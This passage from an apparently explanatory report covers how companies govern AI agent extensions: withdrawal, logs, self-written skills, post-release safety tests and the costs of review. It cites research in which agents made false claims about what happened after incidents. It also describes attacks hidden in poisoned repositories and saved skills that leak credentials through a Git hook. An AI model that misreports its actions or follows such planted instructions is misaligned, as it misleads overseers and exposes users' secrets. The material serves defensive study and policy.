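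Removing the tool from the catalogue stops only new installations. To stop existing ones, the company needs a block enforced by harnesses or a central gateway. It also has to delete any hooks the tool added and end running sessions, since the agent may already have loaded a skill's instructions. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, argues that marketplaces need a kill switch that can disable either an extension or a single permission, and that a disabled extension must actually stop running. A company can test this by trying to call the tool after blocking it. Disabling a single permission would let the company stop an email tool from sending while people keep using it to search.

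Disabling a tool doesn't revoke its access tokens. Anyone who has copied one can keep using it from another computer, so the company has to revoke each token with the service that issued it. It should also replace any other secret the tool could have read, such as SSH keys. Revoking access is easier if each tool has its own credentials. If five tools share a token, revoking it stops all five, so people may hesitate to do it. Claude Cowork gives each session a token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

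Li, Khabra and colleagues note that MCP has no way to revoke a permission a user has granted, so someone also has to delete the saved "Always Allow" entries in each harness. Otherwise a reinstalled copy of the tool could start with the old permissions.

If the tool may be stealing data, the company should revoke the credentials before finishing the inventory. It should also copy the logs before anyone cleans or reinstalls the affected machines.

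### Reconstructing what the tool did

Bouzoukas imagines a finance team whose agent handles invoices. Someone installs an extension that promises to reconcile them, and a week later a supplier reports that a confidential attachment has leaked. Nobody can show which extension ran, what it read or what it sent. Bouzoukas proposes four questions that a marketplace should be able to answer from its own records, and a company can put the same questions to its own logs:

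| Question | Useful records | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | The tool, file hash, user, machine and time of each call | A version number may not identify the code |
| What access did it have at the time? | A dated history of permissions and credentials | Current settings don't show last week's permissions |
| What did it change? | Logs from the services and files that it reached | The harness records only what the agent requested |
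| When was it stopped? | The time of the block, the last successful call and the end of each credential | The date of the decision doesn't show when the last machine complied |

*AC4A* (2026) partly answers the question about access. It describes an access-control system for agents that logs every permission and each time the system uses one to allow or refuse something.

Establishing what the tool changed is harder. Anthropic warns that once a malicious tool output has misled an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In the `postmark-mcp` case, the harness's log would show one recipient and the mail service's log two. A company that routinely compared such logs might find the extra recipient before anyone reported the tool.

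Isolation can make an investigation harder. Cowork's virtual machine keeps out the monitoring software that many companies run on employees' computers, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards.

The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence either. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and made false claims about events in 11%. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that wasn't fully reversible. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, so the user can reject a harmful change, but it can't recall a sent email or a leaked password.

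A company often depends on the marketplace to learn that a tool is dangerous. Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to remove abusive extensions within a stated time, notify affected users and publish how long it typically takes to stop an extension from running. He makes this proposal in an opinion article and doesn't report any marketplace's results. A company can measure its own response by withdrawing a harmless tool without warning and timing how long it takes before the tool no longer runs on any machine. The drill would also reveal any installations missing from the inventory.

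## Tools that agents find or write for themselves

In most of the cases so far, a person chose the tool, even if its publisher later changed it. An agent can also extend itself during a task, and the person who set the task may not notice.

### Four ways an agent can extend itself

Suppose a developer asks which issues nobody has touched for 60 days, and the tracker server has no function for that. The agent can search a catalogue or marketplace for a tool and load it. It can also install a software package that does part of the job, or write a script that goes through the issues one by one. If the script works, the agent can save it with some instructions as a skill, so that the same request takes a single step next time.

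Pi, the small coding agent on which OpenClaw is built, depends on this kind of extension. It comes with only four tools, which read, write and edit files and run commands. Users get everything else by asking Pi to modify itself, and people with no coding skills have done so, according to eWeek's *OpenClaw Success Puts Spotlight on Pi, a Minimalist AI Coding Agent*. Extensions can be reloaded while Pi is running, so the agent can write code, test it and fix it until it works (Ronacher, 2026, *Pi*). Ronacher's agent wrote all of the many skills he uses, and he throws away the ones he no longer needs.

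An agent that writes its own skill avoids some of the dangers of a marketplace, such as downloading a skill with a fake prerequisite added by an attacker. But the agent can still make mistakes, install a compromised package, or copy a bad instruction from a web page into the skill.

### What OpenClaw stores and who is told

By default, an OpenClaw agent saves skills without asking. It can do this during a task or in a background review, which OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes. The review starts after ten rounds of the agent's loop in a conversation, followed by 30 seconds of inactivity. The same model reviews the conversation and can make at most one change, though OpenClaw expects most reviews to change nothing.

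According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the harness copies a saved skill before every change and keeps the newest ten versions. It also logs who changed which skill, when and why, up to 500 entries per agent. A scanner blocks any change in which it finds a critical problem, such as a password in the text. A new skill is available from the next turn, even if the company has restricted the agent to a list of permitted skills, because that list doesn't apply to skills the agent wrote.

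After a background change, OpenClaw's control interface shows the user a "Learned" line with an Undo button. Notices in chat channels are off by default and are never sent to Slack, so someone who uses the agent only through Slack won't be notified of the change. OpenClaw makes these events available to plugins, so a company could write a plugin that records every change for its security team.

OpenClaw used to be more cautious. Its *Skill workshop plugin* described the feature as experimental and off by default. A later blog post, *Skill Workshop*, argued that users should approve each skill first, because they can ignore one bad answer but a bad skill can affect all the work that follows. An earlier edition of *Self-learning* likewise said that every learned procedure stayed pending until someone applied it. The August 2026 release, *v2026.8.1*, made automatic saving the default for new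 installations but kept the agent from rewriting skills that people had written.

Users can still choose a "propose" mode, in which background reviews save drafts for approval. An unofficial guide, also called *Skill Workshop*, warned that upgrading to an October 2026 beta would remove that mode and turn off background learning for anyone who had chosen it, but the current documentation includes the mode again. A company that relies on such a setting should check it after every update to the harness.

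### Flawed tools and poisoned repositories

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents reuse tools they have made. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. Each of their 25 test cases gave an agent two similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool and save it as an MCP tool. In the second, the archive might contain a file named `../etc/passwd`. The two dots refer to the parent folder, so a tool that doesn't check file paths could overwrite a file outside the chosen folder.

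Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction applies the 76% figure to agents in general, but its results table gives that rate only for GPT-4o.

In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool itself was flawed. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. A reviewer who found every flaw in the saved tools would therefore have prevented only about half of the unsafe results.

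In another example, an agent made a tool that removed names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, which left in patients' ages and postal codes that together can identify someone. The tool worked as intended, but the medical records needed different details removed.

The test had only 25 cases, and the best and worst models differed by five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest unsafe rate, also judged the results. The results table doesn't include agents that attempted the second task without a saved tool, so some failures may reflect insecure coding that would have happened anyway.

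The researchers also tested whether agents would turn harmful code from the internet into tools. They inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples, converted each project to text, and asked six models to package it as an MCP tool. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one of the 371 samples (0.27%). Qwen3-235B refused the most, at 7.28%.

Telling the model to assess the project's safety first raised the refusal rate for malicious projects to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company could add that instruction at almost no cost, but the agent would still package nearly a third of them. The company would also need to test how often the instruction makes agents refuse harmless projects.

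These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested newer coding agents on poisoned repositories, but gave them ordinary development work rather than asking them to package the code. When a user asked the agent to set up a project's environment, an attack hidden in a configuration file succeeded 5.6% of the time against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 25.0% against Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code raised an alert in 38.9% of cases and Codex in 32.5%. The tests are too different to measure progress since 2025, but they show that some of these attacks still work on newer agents.

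### How an unsafe skill affects later work

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tracked how skills saved from one task affected later tasks. In one example, a user asks the agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone uses the version-control program Git. The hook sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The user has the agent save the hook as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent sets up the same leak. Without the saved skill, the agent handles that request safely.

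The researchers tested four agents, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes, all running MiniMax-M2.7. They combined the agents with several methods for writing and updating skills, which gave 21 combinations. Each combination worked through 25 series of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each series alternated between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three harmless ones. The last three were harmless and ran in a new session, where only the saved skills carried over.

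All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. The worst combination did harm in about 31% of that session's tasks. With harmless tasks in place of the malicious ones, average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious tasks.

Half of the first 18 tasks were malicious, far more than an ordinary team would give its agent, but a few malicious tasks may be enough to increase harm. In a closer test of two combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks, and only to 41.3% after six more.

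Shao and colleagues had proposed scanning new tools before saving them and having a model check them again on reuse, but hadn't tested the idea. Mao and colleagues built a similar system, SafeEvolve. It removes unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill, ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one, and retires those linked to harm. They tested it on OpenClaw with two skill-writing methods, for a total of 150 new-session tasks:

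| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| The same controls, judging skills only by usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of rule-based checks | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which tries to keep the useful parts | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task in 150 and left the agent much less useful. The paper's abstract correctly stresses that SafeEvolve barely affected usefulness while the agent was learning, but it omits the drop in the new session. Given these results, a company using OpenClaw could reasonably start with the simpler rule-based checks. Even removing skills that weren't useful prevented more than half of the harm.

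### Why ordinary review doesn't fit

Ordinary review depends on a request, a publisher and a fixed version. When an agent writes its own tool, there may be no request. The agent is the only publisher, so there is no separate publisher whose identity or signature can be checked, and the agent can edit the tool an hour later.

Agents can also add or change tools faster than people can review them. Suppose a company has 200 developers and each one's agent saves or edits one skill every working day. If each review takes 15 to 30 minutes, the company would need between 6 and 13 full-time reviewers for these skills alone. At one change a week per developer, it would need one to three.

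*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this growth as a ratchet. An agent adds tools and never gives them up, so a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in use, and safe tools may become dangerous in combination. OpenClaw archives learned skills that nobody has used for 30 days, and Ronacher deletes his, so the survey overstates the problem when it calls the process irreversible. But archiving unused skills wouldn't remove the Git hook in Mao and colleagues' example, because the team uses it all the time.

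### When a script needs a decision

A company can't review every script an agent writes, and it doesn't need to. One workable rule lets the agent write and run scripts freely in a sandbox, but requires an admission decision when someone wants to save a script for reuse, share it, or give it new credentials. Each of these steps lets the script do things or reach people that the original task didn't involve.

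The script that finds neglected issues could go through all of these stages:

| Stage | What changes | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the script once | Nothing lasts beyond the task | Keeps it in a sandbox with a copy of the issues, then deletes it |
| The developer wants it every week | A later session will run it without the original conversation | Has the developer read it, then records the owner, the hash and an expiry date |
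| Another team wants it | It will handle data its author never considered | Gives it a standard review and a catalogue entry, and stops agents from editing the shared copy |
| Someone wants it to close the issues it finds | It needs an account that can change the tracker | Treats it as a new tool and reviews its permissions again |

At the second stage, the developer who asked for the script takes the place of the publisher. They should check what the script would do with a different input, such as an issue whose title contains a command. If the script installed a package, the company should pin that package too.

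A tool like the one that removed customers' names would cause trouble at the third stage. A script that includes issue titles in its report may be harmless for a team whose tracker holds only internal bugs. But if another team's issue titles contain customers' names, the script's report would expose those names to everyone who receives it.

At the fourth stage, the code may change by only one line, but a mistake could now close hundreds of issues. If customers can file tickets, the agent would also read untrusted text while using an account with write access. The company could avoid the new credentials by having the script list the issues for a person to close.

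OpenClaw can support part of this rule. Agents in its sandbox don't get the tool for saving skills, so they can't use it to turn their scripts into learned skills. Outside the sandbox, "propose" mode holds back changes from background reviews, though the agent can still save a skill when a user asks it to. A company that wants a second person to approve each skill would have to add that step itself.

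### Where the rule fails

The rule does not prevent damage on the first run, so the sandbox has to keep the script from accessing a developer's normal credentials.

An agent can also avoid the decision by writing the script again each week. It may produce slightly different code each time, and nobody would review any of it. This is acceptable if each run stays in the sandbox. But if the script behind a weekly report exists for only ten minutes each time, nobody can say afterwards how the agent produced the report. The company could require the agent to keep its code with any result that people rely on.

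Agents can also store procedures outside of skills. An agent might write "use the admin account for closing issues" in its memory file, where a rule about scripts and skills wouldn't cover it. The company should apply the rule to any saved instructions for how the agent should act, even though these are hard to distinguish from ordinary notes.

Reviewers can lose their independence too. OpenClaw lets users ask the agent to read all the waiting drafts and recommend which to keep. That saves time, but the agent may have written the drafts itself, and a busy user may accept its recommendation without reading them. A different model, or at least a fresh session that hasn't seen the original conversation, would give a more independent opinion.

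Finally, unsafe use of a sound tool caused nearly half the failures that Shao and colleagues found, and reading a script before saving it can't prevent such use. So the company has to limit what the tool can reach each time it runs.

### Safety tests that no longer describe the agent

New tools may also let a model do more than its pre-release safety tests showed. Developers run those tests with certain tools in a certain harness, and users can later add tools that extend what the model can do.

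This concern predates today's agents. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues examined ways to improve a finished model, including tools, better prompts and software that organises its work. They estimated that achieving the same gains through training would have taken more than five times as much computing power for most of the methods, and more than 20 times as much for some, though the gains were on particular tasks. Adding such an improvement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

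Developers' safety policies began to account for changes made after a model's safety assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, including major new features, if they made earlier safety reports inaccurate. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. A skill that an agent saved on a customer's laptop would trigger neither rule, because the developer wouldn't know it existed.

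Shao and colleagues also had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise lessons from three rounds of programming tasks. With those lessons in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before, although the model itself had not changed. Results also vary with the harness. In *Beyond the Payload*, an attack hidden in a test file succeeded 51.3% of the time when GPT-5.4 ran a project's tests in Codex, but 11.8% when it ran them in OpenCode.

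A sceptic could argue that an agent that can run any shell command already has most of what a new tool would add. Pi is some evidence for this, since its users build almost everything from four basic tools. The argument is largely right for scripts the agent writes itself. A model that wrote a script once can probably write it again, so a developer who tested the model with a shell and enough time has already tested much of that ability.

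The reply is weaker for tools that provide something a shell can't create, such as a company's credentials, private data or control of laboratory equipment. It also concerns only what an agent can do. Mao and colleagues checked beforehand that an agent with no saved skills handled every harmless task safely, so the later harm came from a change in the agent's behaviour. A test of its abilities alone would have missed that change.

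Developers can test for this by letting an agent extend itself before they measure its safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does so, repeating Shao and colleagues' tests of tool reuse and malicious repositories as part of a wider risk assessment. A company can run a similar test on a small scale by giving the agent a fixed set of harmless tasks with decoy credentials, once with its saved skills loaded and once without. If the agent misuses the credentials only when the skills are loaded, the company knows to inspect those skills. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the harness, and perhaps once a month in between, because the agent may have rewritten its skills since the last run.

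## Judging whether the balance is right, with a worked example

Anyone judging whether a company's process is too strict or too light needs figures from every stage, from the first request for a tool to its withdrawal. Six measures cover most of this if the company counts carefully.

| Measure | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Approval time | The median and the slowest cases at each review level, from the first request to the first working use |
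| Catalogue share | Tools in use that match an admitted version, as a share of all tools in use |
| Refusals | Requests that reviewers refused or narrowed and that developers abandoned, with reasons |
| Updates re-reviewed | Updates examined before agents ran them, as a share of all updates that agents ran |
| Withdrawal time | The time from the first warning to the last successful call on any machine |
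| Incidents by route | Incidents from admitted, unregistered and agent-written tools, each divided by the number of such tools in use |

### How the measures can mislead

If 90 of 100 requests take a day and the other ten take two months, the median approval time is one day. Abandoned requests have no approval time, so a process can appear faster when people give up on it.

A long queue may not be the reviewers' fault. WordPress, software for running websites, has a team that reviews plugins for its directory. On 4 May 2026, the team had 4,770 plugins in its queue, but 3,750 of them were waiting for a reply from their authors (WordPress Plugins Team, 2026). The queue's size also depends on which plugins are counted. The team counted 4,891 on 20 April, but its *Update on the status of the team* (2026) gives a mid-April peak of roughly 1,050, probably because it leaves out plugins waiting on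 their authors.

Refusal rates can change quickly. In its 20 April figures, the WordPress Plugins Team reported rejecting 282 plugins and approving 257, a refusal rate of 52%. Two weeks later the rate was 35%. An assessor should look at several months of decisions and read the reasons, since a refusal for missing paperwork is little evidence that reviewers can recognise a dangerous tool.

Measuring the catalogue share requires finding tools that nobody registered. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. It reads the MCP servers listed in a user's profile but misses those in project files such as `.mcp.json`. In a small test on one workstation, about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. Suppose a scan finds 100 catalogued tools and 20 unregistered ones, which gives a catalogue share of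 83%. If the scan found only a third of the unregistered tools, there are 60 of them and the share is 62.5%.

A tool may also match its catalogue entry only by name. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025), VS Code checked local servers only by name, so a developer could edit the configuration behind an approved name. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* still describes the feature as a preview and recommends a centrally managed settings file instead.

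The assessor has to ask what each review of an update examined. Speakeasy, which sells a system for approving MCP servers, checks approved servers daily for changed permissions and published security warnings. It cautions that these checks can't establish that a server still behaves safely. A company that counted them as reviews could report that it had reviewed 100% of updates even if nobody had examined the code.

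Withdrawal times look short if the company starts counting when it decides to block the tool, even if the first warning came a week earlier. Incident counts can mislead because the company keeps better records for catalogued tools and so detects more of their failures. The number of tools also matters, because three incidents among 400 catalogued tools is a lower rate than one among 30 unregistered tools.

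### A strict process and a light one

A simple model can combine detection and bypass. Let d be the share of harmful tools that reviewers catch among those they see, and b the share of tools that bypass review. The share of all harmful tools that the process catches is then:

d × (1 − b)

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers consider making 500 tool requests to a company each year, including some they never submit. If 1% of the tools are harmful, that makes five harmful tools a year.

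| | Strict and slow | Light and quick |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, d | 90% | 70% |
| Bypass, b | 30% | 5% |
| Harmful tools caught | 63% | 66.5% |
| Harmful tools that get through each year | 1.85 | 1.68 |
| Of these, never reviewed | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Of these, reviewed and missed | 0.35 | 1.43 |

The light process does slightly better even though its reviewers miss three times as many of the harmful tools they review. But the difference is about one harmful tool every six years. If harmful tools arrive at random, the strict process would let fewer through in roughly one year in three, so a company can't choose between the two by comparing a year's incidents.

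The ranking also depends on small differences in the inputs. This table changes one input at a time and keeps the other three fixed:

| Input | Starting value | The strict process wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass of the strict process | 30% | Below about 26% |
| Detection by the strict process | 90% | Above 95% |
| Bypass of the light process | 5% | Above 10% |
| Detection by the light process | 70% | Below about 66% |

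A change of five percentage points or less in any of these inputs reverses the ranking, and few companies could measure them that precisely. A company could estimate d by submitting harmless test tools that imitate known attacks. If reviewers caught 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Showing that a 70% detection rate was really above the 66% threshold would take about 600 test tools.

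Estimating b is no easier, because b describes new tools, while a scan counts all the tools that have accumulated. In Canale and Soulis's model, the number of unapproved tools settles at the number added in each period divided by the share retired. If developers add 25 unregistered tools a year and the company retires 10% of the total each year, the total will approach 250. If it retires half, the total will approach 50. Canale and Soulis add that the total could grow without limit if agent-written tools created further tools faster than the company retired them, but they know of no measurement of how fast tools create other tools.

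A company can use even rough estimates to decide what to improve. In the strict process, cutting bypass by ten points would raise the share caught by nine points, while raising detection to 100% would add only seven. In the light process, raising detection by ten points would add 9.5 points, while eliminating bypass entirely would add 3.5. The company with the strict process should therefore speed up its reviews first, while the one with the light process should start by improving detection.

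The result of a model like this can follow entirely from its assumptions. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, modelled the use of personal AI accounts at work and found that a ban leaves risk near its starting level. But their model of a ban includes none of the seven technical controls that reduce risk, so no other result was possible. They varied several inputs and always found that risk fell as controls increased, which their formulas guarantee. Varying inputs is more useful when a plausible value could change the conclusion, as it can in this section's example.

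### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that harmful tools are as likely to bypass review as other tools. They may be more likely to, since a developer who expects a refusal has a reason not to ask. If they bypass review at twice the average rate, the strict process catches 36% of them and the light one 63%. But they may instead be less likely to bypass it, because an email tool needs credentials and a documentation search may need none. The strict process catches more harmful tools than the light one if they bypass review at less than about 85% of the average rate.

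The formula also assumes that developers don't use a tool after it is refused. If r is the share of refused developers who use the tool anyway, the share stopped is d × (1 − b) × (1 − r). The ranking doesn't change if r is the same for both processes. But developers may take an automated refusal less seriously than a reviewer's explanation. If 6% of refused developers ignored the light process and none ignored the strict one, the strict process would stop a slightly larger share.

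Refusing harmless tools could increase bypass later. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested an admission check that combined fixed rules with a language model. The check let in 7.9% of malicious skills, close to the 10% invented for the strict process, but it also rejected 20% of harmless ones. With that 20% rejection rate, the strict process would refuse about 69 harmless tools a year while catching about three harmful ones. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), several people in critical infrastructure warned that aggressive blocking could push AI use out of the organisation's sight. If developers stop submitting requests after their harmless tools are refused, b rises and the strict process compares even less well.

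Counting harmful tools treats a skill that mislabels bugs the same as one that steals customer data. Suppose one of the five harmful tools each year is severe and does 20 times as much damage as each of the others. The light process still catches 70% of the harmful tools it reviews overall, but only 50% of the severe ones and 75% of the minor ones. The strict process catches 90% of both.

| Process | Minor tools let through | Severe tools let through | Total damage |
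|---|---|---|---|
| Strict for everything | 1.48 | 0.37 | 8.9 |
| Light for everything | 1.15 | 0.53 | 11.7 |
| Strict for potentially severe tools, light for the rest | 1.15 | 0.37 | 8.6 |

The light process now lets through fewer harmful tools, but they cause more damage. The mixed process does best, even though 30% of the potentially severe tools still bypass review. This supports sorting tools by risk, though the advantage over the strict process is small and would disappear if the company often put severe tools in the light queue.

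How long harmful tools stay in use can matter more than how many get through. Suppose the company needs five days to find and withdraw a harmful catalogued tool, but 30 days for an unregistered one. Harmful tools would be in use for a total of about 47 days a year under the strict process and 15 under the light one, because most of those that get past the strict process are unregistered. The strict process would need to cut bypass to about 8% to match the light one. This applies to tools whose harm builds up over time, such as an email tool that copies every message, but less to a tool that steals passwords, which may do most of its damage in the first minute.

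Finally, developers lose time while they wait for approval, even if nobody bypasses the process. Suppose the strict process takes ten working days and the light one takes one, and a developer loses 20 minutes for each day without the tool. If the company cuts bypass of the strict process to 20%, the strict process lets through 0.275 fewer harmful tools a year than the light one, but developers lose about 1,175 more hours. The strict process is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful tool is worth more than about 4,300 hours of work, before counting the reviewers' time. Preventing a leak of customer records could easily be worth that much, but preventing some mislabelled bugs would not be.

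### Deciding which updates people should read

Checking updates adds a second workload. If a catalogue has 200 tools and each is updated 12 times a year, reviewers would have 2,400 updates to check. At 30 minutes each, this would take 1,200 hours a year, about two-thirds of a full-time job.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and cost of running six scanners on 1,477 skills, 886 of them malicious. One of the scanners, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a security audit. The table applies the paper's averages to 2,400 updates, assuming nearly all are harmless and a person spends 30 minutes on each false alarm.

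| Check | Machine time | Fees | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 2 minutes | None | 7.4% | 0 | 0 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rules only | 40 minutes | None | 52.0% | 414 | 207 |
| Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 14 hours | $74 | 88.1% | 398 | 199 |
| Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 52 hours | $3 | 93.0% | 151 | 75 |
| Skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 46 hours | $1,214 | 94.6% | 739 | 370 |

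With the more expensive model, Skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills but raised nearly five times as many false alarms. ClawHub's rules raised no false alarms but missed more than nine in ten malicious skills.

Other methods cost even less to run. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a scanner that sends a language model only the most suspicious passages. Scanning 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34, so 2,400 updates would cost about 60 cents. *SkillGate* (2026) reports an average scan time of 0.8 seconds per skill file, because two-thirds of the files needed no call to a model. At these prices, a company has little reason to leave any update unscanned.

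The false alarms are harder to predict. Some of the harmless skills that Yang and colleagues used were difficult cases that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. On the other hand, when Yang and colleagues looked at ClawHub skills that had SkillSpector reports, they found that SkillSpector advised against installing up to 45.8% of them. If it flagged a company's updates at that rate, people would need about 550 hours to read the flagged ones.

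Badhe and Tiwari tested updates by treating each one as a new admission. Their system caught 92.5% of malicious updates but flagged 37% of harmless ones, often because a developer had rewritten the instructions and the system measured how much the meaning had changed. At that rate, 2,400 updates would produce 888 false alarms and 444 hours of reading.

Using several checks in sequence can reduce this. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) starts with simple rules that clear about 86% of skills. One language model examines the rest, and three others vote on those that still look dangerous. If those three disagree and don't reach a malicious verdict, a person decides. The system costs an average of $0.006 per skill, or about $14 for 2,400 updates. In a test of 390 skills, it caught 94.5% of the malicious ones and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. These results are probably optimistic for updates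 from unfamiliar publishers, because Hou and Yang set the first stage's threshold using scores from the same test.

A company could scan every update and have people read the ones where a mistake would matter most, along with a sample of the rest. Suppose 20 of the 200 tools are at the full review level, and the scanner has skill-vetter's false-alarm rate with Qwen3.6:

| What people read | Updates | Hours |
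|---|---|---|
| Every update to the 20 full-level tools | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged updates to the other 180 tools | 136 | 68 |
| A random 5% of the updates that pass | 101 | 51 |
| Total | 477 | 239 |

This takes a fifth as long as reading everything. If the scanner flagged 37% of harmless updates instead, the total would rise to about 554 hours, still less than half as long as reading everything. The random sample can't show that the remaining updates are safe, because even if all 101 sampled updates were harmless, up to about 3% of those that passed could be harmful.

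The 30-minute estimate may be too high, because many updates change only a few lines. At ten minutes each, people could read all 2,400 in 400 hours. A company with a small catalogue might prefer this manual review to maintaining a scanner.

### Signs of failure in each direction

An empty approval queue alongside many unregistered tools suggests that developers have stopped asking for approval. The assessor should compare the change in the number of requests with the growth in agent use. If twice as many developers use agents as last year but requests have fallen, developers are probably adding tools without requesting approval. It's also a bad sign if every request is for all of a server's functions.

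But an empty queue can also mean that reviewers are keeping up. The WordPress Plugins Team's *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2026) reports that submissions rose from an average of 150 a week in 2024 to about 330 by the end of 2025. After three new reviewers joined, the queue fell to nearly zero by June 2026, even as submissions reached new records.

If a company has a full catalogue and has never refused a tool, that suggests its review is a formality, unless it can give examples of requests that changed during review. If it has none, submitting a few test tools with obvious faults will show whether reviewers are checking. Another warning sign is that reviewers spend the same two minutes on a documentation search tool as on an email tool.

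Some review processes are too slow and also miss too much. If reviewers take three weeks and catch half of the harmful tools they see, while 30% of tools bypass review, the process catches 35% of harmful tools. Cutting bypass to 5% would raise that to 47.5%, and raising detection to 90% instead would raise it to 63%. If requests spend most of the three weeks waiting for someone to open them, the company can shorten the wait without making the review less thorough.
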